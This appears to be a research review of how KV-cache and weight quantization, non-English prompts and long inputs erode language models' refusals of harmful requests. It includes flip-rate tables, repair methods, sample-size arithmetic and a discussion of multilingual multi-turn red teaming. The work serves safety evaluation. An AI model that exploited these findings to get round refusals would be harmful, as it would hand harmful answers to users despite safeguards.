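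Other research tests models on harmful aims that they must infer from a long text. In these tests, a model that fails to understand the text can appear willing to help.

### Compressing only the cache

Xu and colleagues isolated the effect of compressing the KV cache by quantizing only the cache and leaving every weight at 16 bits. They tested eleven chat models, with 3.8 to 72 billion weights, on 1,894 prompts: 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, 320 from HarmBench, the 450 safe and unsafe prompts in XSTest, 541 tests of instruction-following and 63 prompts of their own. WildGuard, a guard model, classified each reply as a refusal or not, and its labels matched those of human raters on 94% of 200 replies.

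Most of the results come from a simulation that rounds each key and value, then converts it back to 16 bits before the model uses it. Each token has its own scale, shared by all its channels. The table gives the conditional flip rate on AdvBench, in percent. The last column gives perplexity at 4 bits divided by perplexity at 16 bits.

| Model | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits | Perplexity at 4 bits |
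|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2 | 90.3 | 80.6 | 80.2 | 6,900× |
| Mistral-7B | 2.7 | 15.2 | 17.1 | 80.2 | 1.03× |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 3.2 | 10.6 | 11.4 | 93.1 | 1.10× |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 1.3 | 5.4 | 20.1 | 83.1 | 1.03× |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.6 | 4.8 | 43.7 | 98.0 | 1.19× |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.0 | 3.7 | 51.6 | 85.5 | 1.09× |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 87.2 | 1.03× |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 58.1 | 1.12× |
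| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 91.8 | 1.02× |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 98.4 | 1.10× |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 50.0 | 1.02× |

Every model lost at least half of its refusals at 2 bits, but the losses began at very different bit widths. Five models kept nearly all of their refusals at 3 bits, while Qwen-2.5-7B had already lost most of its refusals at 4 bits.

The flip rates were mostly higher on HarmBench, whose requests the models refused less reliably to begin with. At 4 bits, 13.3% of DeepSeek's refusals flipped on HarmBench, compared with 3.7% on AdvBench. For Phi, the rates were 15.8% and 4.8%. This pattern would be expected if refusals made by the narrowest margins flip first.

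### A broken model and an undecided one

The two most striking figures at 4 bits, for Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, don't show what they seem to.

The 4-bit cache broke Qwen in general, not only its refusals. Its perplexity rose from 6.52 to 44,985, and WildGuard classified 97.2% of its replies to safe XSTest prompts as refusals, up from 4.8%. A model that answers 90% of harmful requests and refuses 97% of harmless ones is probably producing nearly meaningless text, which WildGuard labels as an answer or a refusal depending on the prompt. However, human raters who were told to count garbled replies as refusals still put the flip rate at 90.5%, which counts against this explanation and is hard to reconcile with such a high perplexity. In either case, an operator who checked perplexity would have noticed the failure at once.

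Xu and colleagues present Mistral as the main example of a silent failure because its perplexity barely changed, but its refusal rate also barely changed, going from 63.1% to 61.9%. The model lost 50 of its 328 refusals and gained about 44 new ones. Mixtral lost about 40 and gained as many. These cancelling flips also appear in the bias tests, and they suggest that both models were near the boundary between refusing and complying on many requests. The paper's phrase "loses 15.2% of its refusals" could be read to mean that Mistral refuses much less often, but the model mostly changed which requests it refused.

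Refusal rates fell sharply in other models at 3 bits, from 93.8% to 47.7% in DeepSeek, from 96.9% to 55.8% in Phi and from 91.9% to 74.6% in Yi-9B. Perplexity rose about ninefold in DeepSeek and fivefold in Phi, so an operator would probably have noticed a problem in both. It rose by only 26% in Yi-9B, so Yi-9B is a better example of a safety loss that perplexity understates.

Perplexity can also rise sharply without a fall in the refusal rate. In Llama at 3 bits, perplexity rose almost fivefold while the refusal rate rose from 93.1% to 96.3%. But part of that increase may come from garbled output. Rounding only the keys flipped 18 of Llama's refusals to compliance, while rounding both keys and values flipped only 8. On the 16 requests where the keys-only version complied and the other did not, the keys-only answers were fluent and averaged 1,137 characters. The other version's answers averaged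 76 characters and were mostly garbled. WildGuard counted the garbled text as refusals, so a conditional flip rate can fall because a model's output has got worse.

### How one channel sets the step for the others

Xu and colleagues explain the losses by the geometry of the keys and values, in which a few outlier channels have much wider ranges than the rest. With b bits and one scale for all the channels, the rounding step is

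step = R / (2^b − 1)

where R is the range of the widest channel. Suppose that channel runs from −15 to 15 and the cache uses 4 bits. R is 30, and the step is 30/15 = 2. Now take a channel that helps the model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, with values between −1 and 1. The nearest grid points are −2, 0 and 2, so every value in this channel becomes 0, and whatever it contributed to the attention score disappears. If the channel had its own scale, the step would be 2/15, or 0.13, and most of the signal would survive.

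The usual approximation for the error variance, the step squared over 12, shows how much separate scales can help. With a shared scale, the variance is proportional to R² in every channel. With separate scales, it is proportional to R_c², the square of that channel's own range. For the set of channels S that matter for refusal, the share of the error that separate scales remove is therefore

1 − (average of R_c² over S) / R²

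Xu and colleagues call this the channel-geometry bound. If three refusal channels have ranges of 2, 3 and 5, the average of their squares is 12.7. Dividing by 900 gives 0.014, so separate scales remove 98.6% of the error. If the ranges are 27, 28 and 30, the average is 804, and separate scales remove only 10.6%. In general, if every refusal channel's range is within a fraction δ of the widest, separate scales can remove at most 2δ − δ², which is 19% for δ = 0.1. The number of bits cancels out of the formula. (The approximation assumes that a channel's values spread over many grid points, so it is only rough for a channel that rounds entirely to zero.)

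Quantizing the keys causes most of the damage. Quantizing only Qwen's keys to 4 bits flipped 92.2% of its refusals, while quantizing only its values flipped 0.6%. The gap was much smaller for Mistral, at 11.6% for keys and 8.8% for values.

The formula accounts for the benefit of finer scales, but it doesn't show that refusals are more fragile than other abilities. Xu and colleagues argue that they are because refusal depends on a few directions that carry little of the signal. Let α be the average energy per dimension in those directions, divided by the average over all dimensions. If the noise is equal everywhere, the signal-to-noise ratio in the refusal directions is α times the overall ratio. An α between 0.001 and 0.01 would make those directions 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable, and the paper's abstract gives this figure as a finding. But the researchers didn't measure α; they chose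 the range because it would account for the gap between refusals and perplexity.

They did measure how far rounding pushed activations along the refusal direction in two models. At 3 bits, the push was 8.2 times larger in Qwen than in Mistral. Most of that difference reflects Qwen's larger error overall, which was 4.5 times Mistral's. The share of the error that fell along the refusal direction was less than twice as large. (Kadadekar's probes of quantized weights measured something else, how far the direction itself had turned.)

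One of the channel experiments also gives some evidence against the idea that small channels carry refusal. Rounding the smallest half of the channels in Qwen's first layer to 3 bits flipped none of its 515 refusals, while rounding a random half flipped 49.3%. In Mistral's most sensitive layer, rounding the smallest half flipped 3.7% and rounding a random half flipped 10.4%. If small channels carried the refusals and a coarse rounding step erased them, rounding the smallest half should have flipped more refusals than rounding a random half, unless the experiment gave the small channels a finer scale of their own.

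### An 8-bit cache in a serving program

To check that the problem also occurs outside a simulation, Xu and colleagues ran Qwen-2.5-7B on an ordinary NVIDIA graphics card with vLLM, a program companies use to serve models to many users. They gave the model 100 AdvBench requests and stored its KV cache in two variants of FP8.

| Cache format | Refusal rate | Refusals flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 99% | baseline |
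| FP8, E4M3 | 93% | 7 of 99 (7.1%) |
| FP8, E5M2 | 69% | 30 of 99 (30.3%) |

The 95% confidence intervals run from 3.5 to 13.9% for E4M3 and from 22 to 40% for E5M2. The 16-bit baseline ran in the same program, so a change of software can't explain these losses, though it might explain those in Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds. This is the study's most practical finding, because an 8-bit cache is a standard option that many people would assume is harmless.

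Evenly spaced 8-bit integers flipped only 0.2% of Qwen's refusals in the simulation. The result differs from FP8's because the formats distribute their precision differently. Between 16 and 32, the FP8 variant E5M2 can represent only 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32, and the other variant, E4M3, has a step of 2. An even 8-bit grid from −32 to 32 has a step of 0.25 everywhere. Close to zero, both FP8 variants are finer than the even grid.

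FP8 represents small values better than the even grid does, so if the coarse shared step were erasing small channels, FP8 should have protected them. It did much worse, so Qwen's refusals probably depend on large values. Xu and colleagues believe that Qwen's refusal channels partly overlap with its outliers, and the FP8 test supports that view better than most of their other evidence. The result may not carry over to other models, since Qwen-2.5-7B was by far the most sensitive of the eleven and the only one they tested with FP8.

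### The 20-prompt diagnostic

The researchers turned the geometry into a test that an operator can run before compressing a cache. It starts with a scan that quantizes one layer at a time, leaves the others at 16 bits and counts the lost refusals. The operator notes the worst layer and how many others exceed a flip rate of 10% or 20%. In the worst layer, the operator then compares a single shared scale with separate scales for each channel, using 20 prompts by default, and calculates the per-channel reduction:

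PCR = 1 − (flip rate with separate scales) / (flip rate with a shared scale)

In Mistral's fourth layer, for example, separate scales cut the flip rate from 34.2% to 7.9%, a PCR of 77%. When the PCR is above 70%, the researchers recommend finer scales, one for every 64 channels, which they call Group-64. When it is below 30%, they recommend keeping the most sensitive layers at 16 bits. For values in between, or when many layers are sensitive, they recommend a mixture of the two approaches. The procedure takes about 35 minutes on one GPU.

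The eleven models scored between 50% and 100%. Xu and colleagues describe three failure modes, including one in which refusal is located entirely in the outlier channels. None of their models is a clear example of that mode, because none scored below 30%.

Twenty prompts are often too few. When the researchers drew random sets of 20 AdvBench requests, the middle 90% of Mistral's scores ran from 0% to 100%. In Llama, more than half of the draws contained no flips, which leaves the score undefined. The same thing happened in OLMo-2-7B, which they had held back to test the method, and they had to use all 63 of their own prompts. They advise adding prompts whenever the uncertainty spans two recommendations. Scanning single layers requires at least 50 prompts in any case.

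The score also did not determine which repair to use. Yi-9B scored 50.0% and Qwen 54.5%, both in the middle band, but the recommended repair was Group-64 for Yi and 16-bit layers for Qwen. For Qwen, the scan of single layers was more informative. Rounding only the first layer to 3 bits flipped 68.8% of refusals, far more than rounding any other layer, so it was clear where to add precision. In Mistral, twelve layers had flip rates above 10%, and keeping a few of them at 16 bits helped less than using finer scales in all of them.

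### What the repairs cost

The repairs reduced the flip rate in all nine models the researchers tried them on. The table leaves out Llama, which had almost nothing to repair at 4 bits. It adds two columns for comparison: the average number of bits per stored value after the repair (counting a 16-bit scale and offset for each group of 64) and the flip rate of an unrepaired cache at the next width tested.

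| Model and bit width | Flips before | Repair | Flips after | Average bits after | Unrepaired, next width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4 | 90.3% | 2 of 28 layers at 16 bits | 1.9% | 4.9 | 0.2% (8 bits) |
| Mistral-7B, 4 | 15.2% | Group-64 | 7.3% | 4.5 | 2.7% (8 bits) |
| Mixtral-8x7B, 4 | 10.2% | Group-64 | 4.2% | 4.5 | 3.2% (8 bits) |
| DeepSeek-7B, 3 | 51.6% | Group-64 | 7.6% | 3.5 | 3.7% (4 bits) |
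| Phi-3.5-mini, 3 | 43.8% | 15 of 32 layers at 16 bits | 6.9% | 9.1 | 4.8% (4 bits) |
| Yi-1.5-9B, 3 | 19.9% | Group-64 | 5.4% | 3.5 | 5.4% (4 bits) |
| Gemma-2-9B, 2 | 91.8% | Group-64 | 2.7% | 2.5 | 0.8% (3 bits) |
| Mistral-Small-24B, 2 | 46.2% | Group-64 | 2.5% | 2.5 | 1.2% (3 bits) |

The repairs take more memory than Xu and colleagues report. Their overhead figures of 7% for Qwen and 47% for Phi are the shares of layers kept at 16 bits. Raising 2 of Qwen's 28 layers from 4 bits to 16 makes its cache 21% larger, and raising 15 of Phi's 32 layers from 3 bits to 16 makes its cache three times as large. Their figure of about 3% for Group-64 appears to be relative to a 16-bit cache. Group-64 adds half a bit per value, which is 12.5% of a 4-bit cache and 25% of a 2-bit one.

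The repair is pointless in Phi because it averages 9.1 bits and still flips 6.9% of refusals, while an ordinary 8-bit cache flips 0.6%. In DeepSeek, Gemma and Mistral-Small, adding one bit without any repair did better than Group-64 but took twice as much extra memory. The repair is clearly worthwhile in Qwen. Without it, Qwen would need an 8-bit cache, since even 6 bits flipped 27.8% of its plain refusals on the researchers' own prompts.

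However, keeping more layers at 16 bits doesn't always help. Keeping Qwen's first three at 16 bits reduced the flip rate to 0.6%, but adding the fourth raised it to 5.8%. Xu and colleagues suspect that a quantized layer performs poorly on clean input from the layer before it. An operator has to test the exact combination of layers.

Changing the rounding method can also reduce flips without using more bits. KIVI, an existing method that gives each key channel its own scale, cut Llama's flips at 2 bits from 58.1% to 17.6% and did not make any model worse. Applying a rotation before rounding, which spreads the outliers over all channels, removed every flip in Gemma at 2 bits but raised Qwen's rate from 80.2% to 92.4%.

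The easiest measure to apply is a system prompt (an instruction at the start of the input) that tells the model to refuse harmful requests. At 4 bits it reduced Mistral's flips from 15.2% to 0.6%, and at 3 bits it reduced DeepSeek's from 51.6% to 11.1%. At 2 bits it increased flips in four of the nine models, including Llama, where they rose from 58.1% to 74.4%.

### Adding filler

None of these tests involves long inputs, since AdvBench requests are only a sentence or so. Xu and colleagues tested whether a fuller cache makes the damage worse. They placed 512 to 8,192 tokens of encyclopedic text, on subjects such as papermaking and tides, before 100 AdvBench requests and quantized the cache to 4 bits. They also reran the 16-bit model at each length to exclude any effect of the filler alone.

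Longer filler did not consistently increase the losses. Qwen-2.5-7B lost between 91% and 100% of its refusals. Mistral-7B lost between 1.5% and 13.8%, and that share rose and fell as the filler grew.

Qwen's result is almost no evidence about the effect of length, because the model had already lost 90% of its refusals without any filler. Mistral lost 15.2% without filler, which left room for an increase, yet it lost a smaller share in every test with filler. But it refused only about 63 of the 100 requests at full precision, so its rates correspond to between one and nine lost refusals, and a test this small could easily miss a real increase of 10 percentage points.

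The researchers consider all of Mistral's rates consistent with 15.2%, given the small samples. That is doubtful for the lowest rate, because if the true rate were 15.2%, the chance of losing at most one refusal in 65 would be less than one in a thousand. Either the filler made Mistral's refusals more stable at that length, or the 100 requests were easier than the full list of 520.

Length may matter less here than in needle tests, where models with quantized weights lose more accuracy on longer inputs. The filler test puts the harmful request last, right before the reply, so the model doesn't have to search for it. Hadeliya and colleagues also found that their agents did better with padding before the task than after it. The filler test doesn't cover the reverse order, which people often use when they give an instruction and then paste in a long document.

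The study also stops at 8,192 tokens, a sixteenth of the 128K that many models accept, so it doesn't show what happens to refusals at 32K or 128K tokens, where compressing the cache is most useful. It tested filler in only two of the eleven models and at only one bit width. Phi-3.5-mini with a 3-bit cache would be a better subject. It accepts 128K tokens and refuses almost everything on AdvBench at full precision, and a 3-bit cache flips 44% of its refusals, so a change in either direction would be easy to see.

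It is also an open question whether compressing the cache weakens refusals further in long conversations. Xu and colleagues tested twelve scripted conversations of up to five turns, in which harmless exchanges led up to a harmful request. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen lost six of its eight refusals and Mistral lost none of its six. Qwen's 75% loss is smaller than its 90.3% loss on single requests, although they describe the result as an amplification of the problem. Six refusals are too few to show that Mistral is robust, since at a flip rate of 15.2% it would keep all six more than a third of the time. Repeating Salmani and Lewis's 51-reply conversations with a 16-bit and a 4-bit cache would show whether compression speeds up the decline that persistent users already cause.

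## Do low precision, other languages and long inputs make each other worse?

Someone who gives a 4-bit model a long document in Korean combines all three conditions. If each condition weakens refusals separately, the combined loss could equal the sum of the separate losses, or it could be larger or smaller, which is called an interaction. Researchers have some safety data on each pair of conditions, but no published study appears to have tested refusals while varying all three.

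### One table, two answers

Measuring an interaction between two conditions requires four refusal rates. The numbers in this table are invented. The odds are refusals divided by all other answers.

| | 16 bits | 4 bits | Points lost | Odds of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 75% | 15 | 9 → 3 |
| Another language | 75% | 50% | 25 | 3 → 1 |

In percentage points, the two conditions make each other worse. Quantization alone lowers the rate by 15 points, and so does changing the language alone. If these losses added up, the last rate would be 60%, but it is 50%, so the interaction is 10 points. There is no interaction in odds, because quantization divides the odds by three in both languages. As with the Korean and Arabic results, odds are the better guide to whether quantization affects one language more than another.

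Real data can behave in the same way. In a regression that Mekala and colleagues fitted to their multilingual retrieval tests, a typical full-precision model answers about 91% of questions correctly in English and 65% in low-resource languages. Quantizing it to 4 bits with AWQ lowers the odds of a correct answer by 16% in both groups. Measured in percentage points, however, accuracy falls by 1.5 in English and 4.1 in the low-resource languages, almost three times as much.

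Rates near 0% or 100% can mislead on both scales. Suppose a model refuses whenever its margin in favour of refusing is above zero, and the margin for some blatant request is 3 units. Quantization reduces the margin by 2 units, and so does switching language. With either change alone, the margin is 1 and the model still refuses, but with both it is −1 and the model complies. A list of such requests would give refusal rates of 100% with neither change, 100% with either one alone, and 0% with both. That is the largest interaction possible, even though the two effects on the margin simply add. If each change reduced the margin by 1 unit instead, all four rates would be 100%, and the test would detect neither effect.

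Safety rates can't fall below zero, which also distorts comparisons between languages. In tests by Al Hakim and colleagues, only 15.2% of Llama-3.1-8B's Korean answers were safe at full precision, so it couldn't lose more than 15.2 points. Gemma-7B with SmoothQuant produced almost nothing but nonsense, and lost 92.9 points in English and 50.9 in Korean. That looks like an interaction in which quantization does less harm in Korean, but the model had no safe answers left in either language. Comparing odds instead of points doesn't help, because the quantized odds are zero in both.

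### Which combinations have data?

| Combination | Refusals or harmful answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Precision and language | 4 and 8 bits, in English, Korean and Arabic | Many languages, some tests below 4 bits |
| Precision and length | 4-bit KV cache with up to 8,192 tokens of filler; some adversarial long inputs | Up to 128K tokens |
| Language and length | Conversations of five turns in seven languages | Retrieval in 26 languages, up to 128K tokens |
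| All three | No known study | Retrieval in 26 languages at 4 and 8 bits, up to 128K tokens |

The best safety evidence is on the combination of precision and language. Across Al Hakim and colleagues' six 4-bit builds, the interaction averages 4.8 points for Korean and 5.6 for Arabic, and it has the same direction when measured in odds. At 8 bits it is only about 1 point. All six builds answered the same 315 requests, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six separate tests would be. There seems to be no comparable test of refusals at 3 bits, where Thomas found wide gaps in perplexity between languages.

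Mekala and colleagues estimated the interaction between precision and length directly, using regressions on the multilingual retrieval test. NF4 multiplied the odds of a right answer by 0.61 at 8K tokens and by 0.47 at 128K. The ratio of the second figure to the first is 0.77, where 1 would mean no interaction. The same ratio is 0.83 for AWQ and 0.91 for 4-bit GPTQ, so all three methods did more harm on the longer inputs.

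These ratios are less certain than their small p-values suggest. The regression gives each model its own starting accuracy but assumes that a quantization method has the same effect on every model, although one Llama build accounts for most of the NF4 loss. It also gives 8-bit GPTQ a ratio of 1.20 with a p-value below 0.001, which would mean that quantization does less harm on longer inputs. That is hard to believe, so ratios of this size may come from differences between models or from chance.

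Xu and colleagues' short filler test found no consistent effect of length on refusals. Banterhearts Research Lab's *Conclusive Report 138-143* (2026) found that adversarial conversations were no more sensitive to quantization than direct requests, but its two judge models barely agreed.

### Longer conversations in other languages

The clearest safety data on language and length come from conversations. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025) tested six models in seven languages, using an automated user that pursued a harmful topic for five turns. They machine-translated the user's messages and used a judge model to assess English translations of the replies. The table gives the share of conversations with at least one unsafe answer up to that point, averaged over the four larger models.

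| | After one turn | After five turns |
|---|---|---|
| English | 21% | 36% |
| Japanese | 34% | 62% |

The paper describes the two effects both as adding up and as compounding, and the figures support compounding. For five turns in Japanese, adding the separate increases in percentage points would give 49%, combining them as odds would give 52%, and multiplying the relative increases would give 58%. The observed figure is higher than all three.

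This is limited evidence about long inputs, because five turns is a short conversation for a model with a 128K-token context window. The measure is also cumulative, so it can't fall as a conversation continues, and some of the rise only reflects the extra chances to fail.

One result suggests how losses could compound. Across all six models, about 29% of conversations began with a refusal, and only 6.6% of those later produced an unsafe answer. For the rest, the figure works out to about 74%. Singhania and colleagues say that an early refusal stays in the context and makes the model less likely to give an unsafe answer later. If so, anything that removes the first refusal, including quantization, could reduce safety more in a conversation than on a single request. But the requests that the models refused at first may be ones they would have kept refusing anyway.

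Not every study finds more harm outside English. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) reports lower rates of harmful answers in isiXhosa and isiZulu conversations and attributes the lower rates to poor machine translation.

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested how many harmful passages guard models caught when the passages were hidden in 250 to 32,000 words of harmless English or Chinese text. With filler from Chinese Wikipedia, the average for six guards fell from 71.7% to 38.7% as the text got longer. With English Wikipedia, the average for the same six fell from about 79% to 29% on a larger set of passages. The drop was smaller with Chinese filler, so it didn't make length more harmful. However, only the filler changed language, and a harmful passage in English might stand out more when Chinese text surrounds it.

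### All three together

Mekala and colleagues' multilingual retrieval test covers all three conditions, but it measures only accuracy. Their regressions test quantization's interactions with length and with language separately. None includes the three-way interaction, which would show whether the gap quantization causes between languages grows with input length.

A new analysis of the same answers could estimate this interaction, though not precisely. Each combination of task, length and language has 50 examples, so a model's accuracy on one combination has a standard error of about 7 points when it is near 50%. Pooling the other languages would reduce the error for them, but the English estimate would still rest on 100 examples at each length. Llama 70B's collapse under NF4 could also dominate the result.

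### How many prompts does a test need?

Suppose a researcher gives each of the four cells in a two-by-two table its own set of n prompts, and that refusal rates are near 50%, where chance variation is greatest. Each rate then has a variance of 0.25/n. The interaction combines four rates, so its variance is 1/n and its standard error is 1/√n. To have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction at the usual 5% significance level, its true size must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for power). For an interaction of 5 points, this gives

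n = (2.8 / 0.05)² ≈ 3,100 prompts per cell

Estimating a three-way interaction takes eight cells, four with short inputs and four with long ones. This doubles the variance of the estimate to 2/n, which raises the required sample to about 6,300 prompts per cell, or about 50,000 in total.

Using the same prompts in every cell lowers these numbers a lot. Most answers don't change when someone quantizes a model, and a request that gets the same verdict before and after adds nothing to the noise. Let f be the share of requests on which the quantized model and the original disagree, in either direction. If the changes in the two languages are unrelated, the number of prompts needed to detect 5 points is roughly

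n ≈ 3,100 × (f in English + f in the other language)

If 5% of verdicts change in English and 15% change in the other language, the two-way test needs about 600 prompts. The three-way test adds the same two terms for long inputs, so it needs about 1,250 at the same rates. Both tests need fewer prompts if the same borderline requests tend to change in both languages and in the same direction.

Verdicts can change more often than this. In Xu and colleagues' main test, a 4-bit KV cache changed Mistral-7B's verdict on about 18% of requests. If verdicts changed that often in both languages, even the two-way test would need about 1,100 prompts.

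Existing multilingual sets are mostly smaller. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) compares English and Somali on 100 prompts, MultiJail has 315 prompts, and Aziz and colleagues used 572 per language. *LongSafety* (2025), a long-input benchmark, has 1,543 samples averaging 5,424 words. The table shows the smallest interaction, in percentage points, that a test on a set of each size would detect with 80% power. The paired columns use the 5% and 15% from the example above.

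| Prompts per cell | Two-way, separate prompts | Two-way, paired | Three-way, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (SomaliBench) | 28 | 13 | 18 |
| 315 (MultiJail) | 16 | 7 | 10 |
| 572 (Aziz and colleagues) | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| 1,543 (LongSafety) | 7 | 3 | 5 |

A paired test of one build on MultiJail could easily miss an interaction of 5 points, the average in Al Hakim and colleagues' 4-bit builds. A three-way interaction would have to be about twice that size to be detected as often.

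Turning off random sampling matters more in a paired test, because random changes of verdict also count towards f. If both languages had the 23.6% flip rate that *The Instability of Safety* found at a temperature of 1.0, the two-way test would need about 1,500 prompts even if quantization changed no verdicts. Averaging several runs of each prompt would reduce this noise, but it wouldn't make up for an unrepresentative set of prompts.

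A test of this size is feasible. Prasad and Pal collected about 2,000 responses for each of their 161 configurations, and found little compounding between quantization and temperature.

A judge that gets worse on long text can also create an interaction in the results by itself. In Chen, Wu and Hu's tests, Llama Guard 4 detected 55.5% of harmful passages in 250-word inputs and 7.3% in 32,000-word ones. If such a judge were given the filler along with the reply, the model would look safer on long inputs than it was. Researchers should give the judge only the request and the reply, and have human raters check its accuracy in each language.

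The researcher also has to decide what counts as the same length in two languages. Hadeliya and colleagues took their unrelated padding from English texts, so it would have to be translated for a Hindi test, and the translation may take up many more tokens than the original. In that case, matching the number of tokens gives the Hindi test less text, while matching the text gives it a longer input and a larger KV cache. The effect of either choice could be mistaken for an effect of language, so the safest design would include both.

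## Do English tests at moderate precision understate the risk of deployed models?

The argument that they do has four premises:

1. Developers test a model's safety at one precision, mainly in English and on short inputs.
2. People run the model at lower precision, in other languages or on longer inputs.
3. The model behaves less safely in those conditions.
4. The extra failures cause harm that would not have happened anyway.

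All four have to hold for the same model, and so far the evidence for them comes mostly from different ones.

### What developers test

Many open models are released at 16 bits and reach users only after someone quantizes them, but some of the largest are now released at 4 bits. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many sub-networks ("experts") for each token. OpenAI stores the expert weights, over 90% of the total, in the MXFP4 format. Each of these weights takes 4 bits, and every block of 32 shares an 8-bit scale, so the average is 4 + 8/32, or 4.25, bits per weight. When the other weights are included, the file sizes imply an average of about 4.5 bits per weight for the larger model and 5.3 for the smaller one.

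OpenAI rounded these weights during post-training, when it also taught the models to refuse harmful requests. The models therefore learned to refuse with the rounding error already present, and people who download the release presumably run the same weights that OpenAI tested.

Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* describes a similar approach, called quantization-aware training, and reports every benchmark result at 4 bits. The company's reason was that reasoning models write very long outputs and often perform much worse when quantized after training. *Kimi K3*, the model card for a 2026 successor with 2.8 trillion weights, describes using 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations from supervised fine-tuning onwards.

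These models were tested at the same weight precision as the released versions, but the tests leave gaps in language and input length. OpenAI tested gpt-oss in 14 languages using knowledge questions rather than harmful requests. The smaller model answered 81.2% correctly in Spanish and 50.1% in Yoruba, so its understanding of harmful requests probably also varies a lot by language. The model card's safety chapter has sections on disallowed content, jailbreaks, conflicting instructions, hallucinations and bias, but none on languages other than English or long inputs.

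Kimi K3 accepts a million tokens, and its model card includes a web-research score obtained with the full window. The card's results table contains no refusal tests, though the card links to a longer technical report. Refusals appear in the card only for rival models on a coding benchmark, where they lower the score. So developers test low precision, other languages and long inputs, but mostly to measure ability.

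Reports on commercial models don't have to state the numerical precision or language of their tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' reports with a European standard for drawing out a model's full abilities during tests. The standard's examples include computing time, tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering, but not precision or language.

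### Builds made by other people

A developer's tests at 4 bits no longer apply once someone quantizes the model again. *Kimi K3 W4AFP8* describes a build that converts Kimi K3's expert weights from one 4-bit format to another. The new build has one scale for every 128 weights instead of every 32, and it uses a different 8-bit format for activations. It scored within two standard errors of the original on all four accuracy benchmarks used to compare them.

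The official Kimi K2.6 has 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, while *Kimi-K2.6-MXFP4* rounds both to 4 bits, though a user would see "4-bit" on both versions. The MXFP4 build's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 89.62% to 89.05%. The test is scored from the probabilities of the answer options, without the chat format, so it couldn't have shown whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

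These checks fit Kadadekar's description of common practice, in which people screen quantized builds on quality first and test safety later, if at all. The hidden dangers among Kadadekar's builds showed that a good quality score can't replace a refusal test. But the study covers no prompts in languages other than English and no model above the 7B class.

### What people run

Nobody seems to have published figures on how often people use each precision. Ferrara writes that almost every model with a broad audience is quantized, and Kadadekar calls quantization part of the default path for running models locally, but neither gives counts. Hugging Face, the main site for open models, shows downloads per repository. A GGUF repository often holds a dozen bit widths, so the total doesn't show which one people downloaded or whether they used it.

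Hosted models are harder to check. Google Cloud's *Kimi K2 Thinking*, the documentation for a hosted version, says that the model supports 4-bit inference and that this roughly doubles its speed, but the service doesn't necessarily run it that way. A host can also compress the KV cache without changing the weights. In Xu and colleagues' test, an 8-bit cache removed 7 to 30% of Qwen-2.5-7B's refusals.

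No doubt many people run quantized models, and many of them write in languages other than English. But the average risk in use is the failure rate in each condition weighted by that condition's share of use, and nobody can calculate it without those shares.

### How much would an English test miss?

The size of the error is easier to estimate for a single user. Suppose a developer tests a model in English at 16 bits, and someone then uses a 4-bit build in Korean. The table uses Al Hakim and colleagues' results to divide the difference between these cases into two steps. The figures are the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer; nonsense answers don't count as harmful.

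| Model | English, 16 bits | Change from switching to Korean | Further change from 4 bits | Korean, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.9 | +33.9 | +4 to +6 | 45 to 47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (GPTQ) | 16.0 | +10.3 | −5.8 | 20.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B (GPTQ) | 12.5 | −2.0 | +3.2 | 13.7 |

The English test understates the rate of harmful answers for all three models, by about 40 points for Gemma and 1 point for Qwen. In Gemma and Llama, all or most of this error comes from the difference in language. A developer who could run only one more test of these models should have tested the 16-bit version in Korean, because a 4-bit test in English would have changed the estimated rate very little.

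Qwen's rate of harmful answers rose noticeably only when 4-bit precision and Korean were combined, and then not by much. Testing either change alone would miss this increase. Qwen gave harmful answers to 12.7% of the requests at 4 bits in English and 10.5% at 16 bits in Korean, both close to or below the original result.

English tests at moderate precision don't always understate the risk of deployed models. In Arabic, the GPTQ build of Llama gave slightly fewer harmful answers than the original did in English, because most of its answers were nonsense. Prasad and Pal found that seven of nine 4-bit models were no worse than their originals in English. For 4-bit models in English, then, a 16-bit test may be imprecise for a particular build but not too optimistic on average.

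### Ferrara's case for naming the precision

In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, an article for Tech Policy Press, Ferrara (2026) argues that a safety evaluation is valid only for the version it tested. Ferrara wants evaluations to record the model's precision and configuration, and any test used for certification to include open-ended writing in more than one language. A model can pass the usual short tests, which check whether it refuses or picks the right option, and still produce stereotypes when it writes freely. Ferrara also argues that better compression won't necessarily improve behaviour, because quantization methods are designed only to preserve ability.

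The article appeared in August 2026 and rests on an earlier version of the QuantiBias study. The current paper contradicts it on two points.

The article states that precision labels understate how compressed builds are by a factor of three to 14. In the current paper, Ferrara measured the files and found that they store up to 44% more bits per weight than their names suggest, so the labels overstate compression. The newer measurements should replace the older claim. The practical advice stays the same, because a name that is wrong in either direction is a poor record of what someone tested.

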